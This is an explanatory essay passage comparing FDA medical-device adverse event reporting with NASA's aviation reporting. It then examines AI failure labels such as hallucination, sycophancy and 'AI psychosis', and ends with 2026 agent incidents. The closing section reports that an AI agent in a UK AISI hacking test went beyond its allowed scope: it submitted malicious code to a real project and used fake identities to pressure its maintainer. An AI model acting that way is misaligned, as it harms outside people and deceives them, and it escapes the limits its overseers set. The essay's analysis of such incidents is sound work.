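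Manufacturers sometimes make the opposite mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices that use machine learning and found only two filed as deaths. Both concerned a blood glucose monitor, and according to their text, neither death was related to the device. Two reports are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that confusion about the categories explains part of the misfiling.

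### Late reports

A correctly coded report is of limited use if it arrives a year late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes a study of 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

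Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days. In the remaining 15.5%, the manufacturer's date was missing or invalid. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts and includes the undated reports in the total.

| Event type | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
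| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

BMJ Group's announcement said that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes 685,094 undated reports as well as the 600,497 known to be late, so it is close to the maximum possible number of late reports rather than a count of them. The study also relied on the manufacturers' dates, so a company that misstated when it learned of an event could appear to be on time.

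Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies were probably late less often than the overall figures imply. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk devices.

BD, which makes infusion pumps, had one of the largest numbers of late reports. It told MedTech Dive that it had not held back customers' complaints. It said that after an inspection in March 2020, it had reviewed two million service records, some from 2018, and reported the events it found there. If so, the reports were late mainly because BD had not recognized that events in its own records were reportable, and outsiders could not have known about them.

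The researchers wanted the FDA to send warning letters, follow up on them, and consider publishing a list of companies or devices with many late reports. They also suggested requiring the manufacturer to enter the date it learned of the event. That last change seems easy to make and would at least show how many of the undated reports were late.

### Alternative summary reporting

For about twenty years, some manufacturers could keep certain events out of the public database. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped design the arrangement, told KFF Health News that about 15 people had to review the thousands of reports arriving each month. Many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies periodically send in a spreadsheet of familiar problems, so that reviewers could look for new problems or sudden increases.

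The FDA began this programme, called alternative summary reporting, in 1997. It eventually granted 108 exemptions for what it considered well-known risks of particular devices. Companies still had to report deaths individually, except for some sudden deaths in patients who had received certain heart valves at least five years earlier.

The programme was a sensible way to handle a staff shortage, but the FDA did not publish the spreadsheets. Kessler recalled that the list of exempt devices was public at first and covered only a few products. By 2019 the FDA would not give reporters a full list. Robert Califf, who led the agency until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

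After a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files, so a surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the total.

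In a 2004 article in a surgical journal, S. Lori Brown, then at the FDA, described more than 5,100 hidden stapler reports. But a surgeon would have had to know about that article to realise that MAUDE was incomplete.

Journalists brought the programme to wide attention. In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) showed that makers of breast implants had used summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries. The known number rose above 350,000 after the FDA disclosed more, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. Its reporters had searched public records for passing references to exemptions and questioned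 the FDA for months before it confirmed them.

The FDA ended the programme that June. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, announced the decision in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He said the FDA had been winding the programme down since 2017, when it began requiring a public companion report with the number of events in each summary. The agency revoked the thirteen manufacturers' remaining exemptions and released the old files, which contain more than six million records.

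KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted each report number once and found 5.7 million incidents. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million and dental implants for 2.1 million, together nearly four-fifths of the total. Breast implants accounted for almost half a million reports and staplers for more than 66,000.

Shuren defended the programme by saying it let reviewers concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. That defence is fairly convincing for glucose meters that lost power or arrived damaged, but much less so for staplers, because their risk was "well known" mainly to the FDA and the manufacturers. Soon after the March 2019 story, the agency began a safety review of staplers. By October 2021 it had issued new guidance and placed the devices under closer oversight.

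The rule excluding deaths also failed in some cases. KFF Health News found 176 deaths in the files, 59 of which did not qualify for the heart-valve exception. That is a tiny number among millions, but these were the errors the rules were most clearly meant to prevent. The FDA said it usually contacted the manufacturer about such reports and asked for a correction or an individual report, but only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised in later summaries.

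### Summaries after 2019

By the time the old programme ended, the FDA had already opened a successor, which allows quarterly summary reports for about 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types. The new programme is more open, because the summaries go into MAUDE, and narrower, because companies may use them only for malfunctions, not for deaths or serious injuries.

The law also lets a manufacturer ask for its own exemption. Before 2019, the FDA had granted exemptions that let makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, combine injuries alleged in lawsuits. A single public "injury" report could cover as many as 1,175 cases, listed in a spreadsheet that the public could get only by special request. Edwards Lifesciences used another exemption to report in summary form more than 1,800 deaths of patients with one of its heart valves. The company said this avoided counting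 deaths twice, since a medical registry already tracked every patient.

Anyone who counts reports instead of events will badly underestimate harms from medical devices. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study, published in November 2026, which found that manufacturers increasingly relied on summaries, through exemptions the FDA never made public. In 11% of the reports, the manufacturer wrongly indicated that there was only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

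The study also found that the device codes often contained very little information. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it chose "insufficient information". Either answer can be honest, because the device may no longer be available to examine. In one fatal case that KFF Health News described, the hospital threw the stapler away after the operation. But these codes also let a company report that a patient was harmed without naming a fault in its product, and an analyst who searches for a particular fault won't find the case.

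The FDA is replacing the database. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to combine seven older databases and publish reports as they arrive. It started with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but in July its device data page still described the move as upcoming.

Marty Makary announced the new system, AEMS, as FDA commissioner. In 2013, as a professor at Johns Hopkins, he had said the sparse injury reports on surgical robots were signs of a "haphazard" system that was "not independent and not transparent". AEMS should improve transparency, since doctors will have one place to search. The announcement did not cover who chooses the event type, so presumably the manufacturer still will.

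### Why pilots did not trust their regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountainside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach, and the crew took this to mean they could safely descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

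In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme that offered people some protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Pilots were still wary, because the FAA also enforced the rules. A pilot who reported descending too early would be confessing to the agency that could suspend his licence. Even if the FAA kept its promise about the report, an inspector who had read it would know where to look for other evidence.

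The FAA recognised the problem and asked NASA to take over. NASA knew aviation from its research, but it had no power to discipline pilots and no airline to protect. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has since received more than two million reports. Most come from pilots, but controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can also file them. The FAA pays for the system, so it is not financially independent of the regulator.

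### Immunity, names and coding

The "immunity" that pilots get is narrower than the word suggests. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

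- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Removing names gives the reporter a second kind of protection. The form has an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to phone the pilot about anything confusing. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. The pilot can use the strip to prove that the report was on time. Analysts also remove or generalize other details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date and time. However, NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

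NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, then code the report. The pilot describes what happened and fills in some basic facts, while the analysts decide what kind of event it was and which factors contributed. In the TWA case, a pilot and a controller might have blamed each other. An analyst could code the event as a misunderstanding about a clearance and group it with similar reports from other airlines.

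NASA's analysts share some problems with the people who code drug reports. They were not on the flight, usually have only one person's account, and can disagree about causes. But they gain nothing by choosing a milder term. NASA also publishes the pilot's narrative with the codes in a database, so outside researchers can read the account and classify it differently.

### What NASA cannot do

Voluntary reports do not show how often something happens. If 200 pilots report entering a runway without permission, it happened at least 200 times, assuming the accounts are true and no two describe the same event. The real number could be 300 or 3,000. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots have heard of the programme. Immunity also affects what people report. Pilots have more to gain from reporting a mistake to NASA when they know a controller saw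 it than when they think nobody noticed.

NASA analysts choose only some of the reports they receive for detailed coding and entry into the public database, so even the proportions in the database partly reflect NASA's priorities.

Compulsory reporting has not solved this problem for devices. The FDA says its data cannot provide rates either, because many events go unreported, nobody has confirmed that the device caused the harm, and the agency does not know how often people use each device. A manufacturer can report only what it hears about, and doctors and patients have no duty to tell it.

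NASA's more serious limitation is that it cannot make anyone act. When analysts see a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else could fix it, and the recipient decides what to do. NASA cannot ground an aircraft, order a redesign or require an airline to respond. It also cannot ask the pilot for more information once it has returned the identification strip. The FDA, by contrast, can demand further details from a manufacturer and has legal powers over the product.

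### Independence of the reporter, the coder and the holder

Calls for "independent" reporting can refer to the reporter, the coder who categorises the report, or the organisation that keeps it. Reporters are independent if they can describe an event without being punished for it and have no product to protect. Coders are independent if they have no stake in which category they choose. The organisation is independent if it answers neither to the people the reports might embarrass nor to those who might punish the reporter.

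| | FDA device reports | NASA aviation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Usually the manufacturer, which has a product to protect | Often the person who made the mistake, with limited protection from punishment |
| Coder | The same manufacturer | NASA's analysts |
| Holder | The FDA, which is separate from the manufacturer and regulates it | NASA, which is separate from the airlines and has no power over pilots |

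Reporters in both systems have some stake in what they report, which is hard to avoid because the people who know most about a failure are usually the ones involved in it. A pilot may leave out an embarrassing detail even with immunity, but this affects only the account of the event. A manufacturer's interest can also affect how the event is categorized.

The history of summary reporting also shows that whoever holds the reports needs a duty to publish them as well as independence from the manufacturer. The FDA had the stapler reports all along but kept them from surgeons, largely because it was short of staff and thought the problem was familiar. No company could have withheld them from surgeons without the agency's permission.

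NASA gets candid reports partly because it can't punish anyone, and giving it the FDA's powers would bring back the fear that drove pilots away in 1975. This trade-off between candour and enforcement power matters less for device manufacturers, which must report whether or not they trust the FDA. It matters more for an engineer or a nurse who knows something that the company has not reported. It would also matter for AI, where *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours adverse event reporting.

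Independent coding has no such drawback. The FDA already holds the manufacturers' narratives, and the JAMA Internal Medicine researchers found tens of thousands of deaths in them using software and a sample of manual checks. The agency could run a similar search on new reports and have its own staff read any that mention a death, whatever box the manufacturer ticked. This would not help with events the company left out or described too vaguely. But it would take away the manufacturer's control over which deaths the agency reviews, without changing the reporting duty or the FDA's powers.

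## "Hallucination", "sycophancy" and "AI psychosis"

People can describe a chatbot's failures with whatever word has caught on, while drug and device companies have to choose terms from an official list for problems with their products. "Hallucination" is now the usual word for a confident false statement, and "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear. "AI psychosis" refers to delusions that appear or get worse in someone who spends a lot of time talking to a chatbot.

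### From sharper faces to false statements

*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) used the word "hallucinated" to describe something useful. The paper, from Carnegie Mellon University, presented an algorithm intended to help computers recognise faces in surveillance footage, where a face may be only a few pixels wide. The algorithm learns what faces usually look like and uses this knowledge to add detail that the camera missed. Its images had 16 to 64 times as many pixels as the originals, and the paper described the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated".

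"Hallucination" became a criticism when researchers applied the word to language. Neural translation systems, which came into use in the mid-2010s, sometimes produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the original. Ji and colleagues note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) that an early comparison described this problem without using the word "hallucination". Other translation researchers soon adopted the word. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers working on automatic summaries then changed its meaning slightly, using it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true.

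A chatbot often has no original document to depart from, so the meaning of "hallucination" shifted again, towards falsehood. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022 Meta put a similar warning on Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the model two days later. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and newspapers adopted the word.

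Developers did not invent "hallucination" to excuse their products, although the word proved convenient for that. A user who reads that a model may hallucinate learns to expect mistakes, but not how many to expect or who is responsible for preventing them.

The older meanings are still in use, so two published "hallucination rates" may measure different things. If a summary of an article on French politics adds that Paris is the capital, which the article never mentions, the addition is a hallucination by the summary researchers' definition but not by the chatbot one. If the summary repeats a mistake from the article, that is a hallucination only by the chatbot definition. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases, found 333 papers that defined the term for language models, and concluded that there was no consistent definition.

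### "Confabulation" and "bullshit"

Maleki and colleagues also describe two objections to the term "hallucination" from the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The first is that a chatbot has no senses, so it can't perceive something that isn't there. The second is that naming a software fault after a symptom of schizophrenia adds to the stigma patients already face.

Most of the proposed replacements have one of these problems too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". A footnote mentions complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented events and believing them. It is a somewhat better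 metaphor because it refers to producing a false account rather than seeing something that isn't there, but it does not remove the stigma.

NIST's definition is also broad, covering output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the conversation. NIST then describes confabulations as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". This explanation is more useful than the name because it presents them as a property of the product, which a reader could easily miss in the word "hallucination".

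Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, proposed the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination" in 2024. They took it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They argue that a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, predicting plausible text, so nothing unusual happens when it gets a fact wrong. They think "hallucination" also misleads engineers, who may expect that connecting a model to a reliable source will stop it from making things up. Their popular article in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, adds that a chatbot is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

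This is a good corrective to the idea of a healthy mind that occasionally misperceives the world, but it probably goes too far. Researchers have found signals inside language models that help predict whether an answer is accurate, which would be surprising if nothing in the models tracked the truth. "Bullshit" would also be useless as a category for incidents, because if the word applies to every output, an analyst would have to count all the correct answers too.

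### OpenAI's account of the cause

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known explanation from a developer. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and traces them to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. It can learn spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can only memorise them, and it has little to learn from if a date appears just once. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

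Behind this is a link between writing a true statement and recognising one. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it by how probable the model considers each statement. The researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are and is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is small too, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model that misclassifies 10% of the mixture will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

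In the second stage, developers refine the model, partly to reduce such errors. The researchers say hallucinations persist because of how most tests are scored. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score −0.8 on average. The researchers want the main tests rescored to reward admitting uncertainty, and think that adding a few special hallucination tests would achieve little.

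The explanation is convincing, and it makes it harder for developers to present hallucinations as a mystery. It also spreads responsibility widely, because the whole field shares the tests, but OpenAI decides which tests to train for and which scores to advertise. Still, a company that taught its model to admit ignorance before benchmark scoring changed would fall behind on the leaderboards.

### When the falsehood is about a person

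In 2023 ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington's attorney general. According to the summary, the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money while he held a post at the foundation. Walters had never held the post, and the real complaint was nothing like the summary.

A researcher testing ChatGPT would have recorded the output as another hallucination. Walters called it defamation and sued OpenAI in a Georgia court that June. An error rate describes the model's average performance, but calling the output defamation shifted the focus to one statement, the person it may have hurt, and whether OpenAI took enough care.

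Walters lost in May 2025, when the judge ruled that he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or had acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. So the legal name does not guarantee a remedy, but it did lead a court to examine OpenAI's conduct, which nobody has to do when a model gets a test question wrong.

### "Sycophancy"

AI researchers used "sycophancy" well before most chatbot users had heard the term. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used it for models that repeated a user's own opinions back to them. Later research linked this behavior to training on human ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to agree.

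The word "sycophancy" reached a wider public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. Users had been posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI described the behaviour as sycophantic and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

"Sycophancy" is hardly a euphemism, and OpenAI's explanation pointed to one of the company's own training decisions. But the label covers both praise for a bad poem and encouragement to stop taking an essential medicine, so it doesn't indicate how serious a case is. It also suggests that the model has a servile character. Human flatterers usually want something from the person they flatter, but here the company stands to gain if people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

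Sycophancy also overlaps with hallucination. If a user insists that seven times eight is 54 and the chatbot agrees, the reply is both false and flattering. One tester might record it as "hallucination" and another as "sycophancy", and neither would be wrong because there are no shared coding rules. Both categories would then be undercounted, which is another case of signal dilution.

### "AI psychosis"

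Østergaard, who objected to "hallucination", was also early to suggest, in 2023, that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. The phrase "AI psychosis" came later, mainly through the press. In 2025 journalists reported on users who had become convinced, over long conversations, that they had made great discoveries or that the chatbot was conscious. Some writers prefer a variant of the phrase, as Raicu does in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

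"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and some psychiatrists dislike the term. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disordered thinking, but most reported cases mainly involve delusions. The phrase also implies that the chatbot caused the illness. Someone at the start of a manic episode may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness is at least as likely to have caused the heavy use as to have resulted from it. The chatbot could still worsen the illness by agreeing with everything the person types.

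Other critics have the opposite worry, that talk of mental illness shifts blame from the company to the user. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* objects to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's explanation of the company's earlier restrictions on ChatGPT. He said the company had been careful because of mental health issues, and that this had a downside for the "many users who had no mental health problems".

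Both complaints are reasonable because the phrase is ambiguous. "AI" suggests that the machine is the cause, while "psychosis" names a condition of the person, as "excited delirium" did. Altman's distinction is a limited defence, though, because the company knows that a product with hundreds of millions of users will always have many who are ill.

### The numbers OpenAI published

OpenAI published its first figures on the subject on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The post uses three categories, none of which is "AI psychosis" or "sycophancy". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

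| OpenAI's category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Like counts of adverse events in drug safety, these counts don't establish what caused the distress, and ChatGPT may not have contributed to any of it. Drug-safety analysts can compare one drug with others, but OpenAI did not compare its counts with figures for people who don't use ChatGPT or with its own counts from earlier months.

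OpenAI chose the categories, and how it defined them affects the figures. Its internal guide also covers "isolated delusions", which it treats as less severe than psychosis or mania. The published 0.07% is for emergencies, so it may leave out a user who seems well except for one false belief, strengthened by months of chatting. Many of the cases that journalists call "AI psychosis" look like that. The suicide figures use two definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Applying the wider definition to users would presumably have produced a figure above 0.15%.

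OpenAI, which also built the detection system, warns that rare events are hard to measure. Suppose, for example, that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them, or 560. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds 999 people. The detector then flags 1,559 people, more than twice the true number, and nearly two-thirds of them are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to catch more real cases, but its announcement does not include the detector's error rates.

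Psychosis and mania also look seven times rarer as a share of messages than as a share of users. A weekly rate can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing whether the same people appear each week. 560,000 people a week could mean 560,000 a year if they are always the same people, or about 29 million if they are new every week.

OpenAI published mainly relative improvements for ChatGPT's replies, the part it controls most directly. It estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesired replies in real conversations by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which are very different amounts of harm.

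The company did give absolute scores on deliberately difficult test conversations. On those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated marking rated 92% of the updated model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 39% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated marking was too generous.

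The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people who each labelled half the replies "desirable" at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is only moderate agreement.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these figures and explaining their weaknesses. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or gave advice, but OpenAI had the final say in all five decisions: it named the categories, added two of them to its standard safety tests, assigned conversations to them, set the thresholds and kept the conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to release people's most distressed messages. But GSK eventually let outside researchers read patients' records from Study 329 under supervision, and something similar should be possible here.

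### What the attorneys general called it

Six weeks later, American state attorneys general used different words for the same kind of harm. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, they told AI companies to reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) counts 42 attorneys general and 13 companies. The incidents that prompted the letter included the suicides of teenagers in Florida and California, hospitalisations for psychosis, and domestic violence.

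The phrase "delusional outputs" applies the psychiatric word to the product instead of the user. It describes software no more accurately than "hallucination" does, but it suits officials who enforce consumer law. The officials also called such outputs "dark patterns", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a term usually used for designs that manipulate people, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The letter connects the outputs to existing duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products.

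In a sample conversation from OpenAI's announcement, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT gently tells him that this is impossible. If ChatGPT had agreed with him, much would depend on whether people called the failure "hallucination", "sycophancy" or "AI psychosis".

| Label | What the label records | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The reply is false | The model's accuracy |
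| Sycophancy | The reply agrees with the user | The model's training or character |
| AI psychosis | The user has delusions | The chatbot, the illness or both |
| OpenAI's psychosis and mania category | The user may be having an emergency | Not stated |
| Delusional output, as a dark pattern | The product encouraged a delusion | The company's design |

The attorneys general have the clearest account of who should fix the problem, but "dark pattern" suggests that a company wanted the result, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. The letter's argument about defective products looks stronger, because a product can be defective without the company intending it.

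Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The safety allegation depends largely on how OpenAI described its product and what the product did, so the states may not need to settle whether "AI psychosis" is a real condition.

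### Does human-like wording change whom people blame?

Many objections to these labels rest on the idea that describing software as if it were a person takes the blame off its maker. Companies have occasionally tried to shift blame this way. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on a refund policy that the chatbot made up.

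Experiments on ordinary readers have produced mixed and mostly weak results. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

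The researchers report that the first version lowered the responsibility people assigned to the company (p = 0.036). But the company's average ratings were 72 in that version and 69 in the other, a small difference in the opposite direction, and the chatbot's averages were almost identical (50 and 49). The reported effect comes from a statistical model that lets the effect of wording vary with people's experience with AI. In such a model, the p-value for wording applies to people with one particular level of experience, not to the average reader. This is weak evidence that human-like wording protects companies. In further experiments for a dissertation, Petersen (2025) found that such wording can increase the responsibility people assign to an AI for both good and bad outcomes.

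A much larger experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little evidence that wording changes readers' views. In it, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, safety testing and loss of control. The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as its presence. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including the developer's responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other.

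To check that reading could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But their rankings of users and developers barely moved either, so the experiment may not have been very sensitive to changes in blame. The participants also read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents, whereas Petersen and Almor changed the description of the harmful event itself, which is closer to what happens when a company reports a failure.

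Studies of trust and blame in other settings also give the critics little support. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people which of two fictitious products they would trust more. Human-like wording made no overall difference, although it seemed to matter for some combinations of product and phrase. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants judged an adviser whose bad advice had cost someone money. They assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the adviser was a person or an AI, but describing the AI in human rather than mechanical terms had no significant effect on its own.

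None of these experiments isolated the word "hallucination", and one reading session is weak evidence about the effects of hearing it for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Ibrahim and Cheng which found that human-like descriptions are becoming more common even in the abstracts of computer science papers. Any slow effects of such exposure would be very hard to measure.

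Presenting a whole product as human-like may have a stronger effect than a single word. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more developed thoughts and emotions than other participants did. Videos presenting them as machines or tools did not change those beliefs. If that result holds up, a company that advertises its chatbot as a friend probably does more to humanize it than a journalist who writes that it hallucinated.

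## AI agent misbehaviour in 2026, as told by developers and by outsiders

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, opening websites and writing files with little supervision. The fullest record of what it did is usually a log, which its developer often holds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published accounts of misbehaviour by their own agents. In a few cases an outsider described the same event, so readers can compare the two versions.

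### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found no evidence of real-world harm.

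AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It counted 19 "unsanctioned" actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a different figure, nine runs out of 43. Both figures are correct. AISI's headline number is 8% of runs across all seven models, while Anthropic counted only its own model, Mythos 5, which gives 21% and makes that model look worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was one run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs.

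Anthropic published that assessment on 23 October. AISI (2026) released its own analysis the same day, with details in a technical paper. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two analyses, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes some of Anthropic's judgements.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
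| Name for the event | "Unsanctioned" actions, "alignment failures" | "Unsanctioned actions", "a severe form of dishonesty" |
| Suggested cause | "Motivated reasoning", and training that may not carry over to long tasks | A kind of "momentum" once the attack had begun |
| Severity | A "serious incident" without real-world harm | About as severe as a Mythos 5 incident it had already published, but more dishonest |
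| Role of test conditions | AISI's own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree" | Faulty instructions made it very hard to succeed within the rules |
| Why newer models did better | Better training or awareness of being tested, and AISI can't tell which | Better training may have contributed |

"Unsanctioned" is a mild word. Anthropic defines it as going beyond the intended scope of the test, which would cover both downloading the wrong file and deceiving a stranger. AISI was already using the word in August, before Anthropic had published an analysis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of that month, uses "unauthorized" instead.

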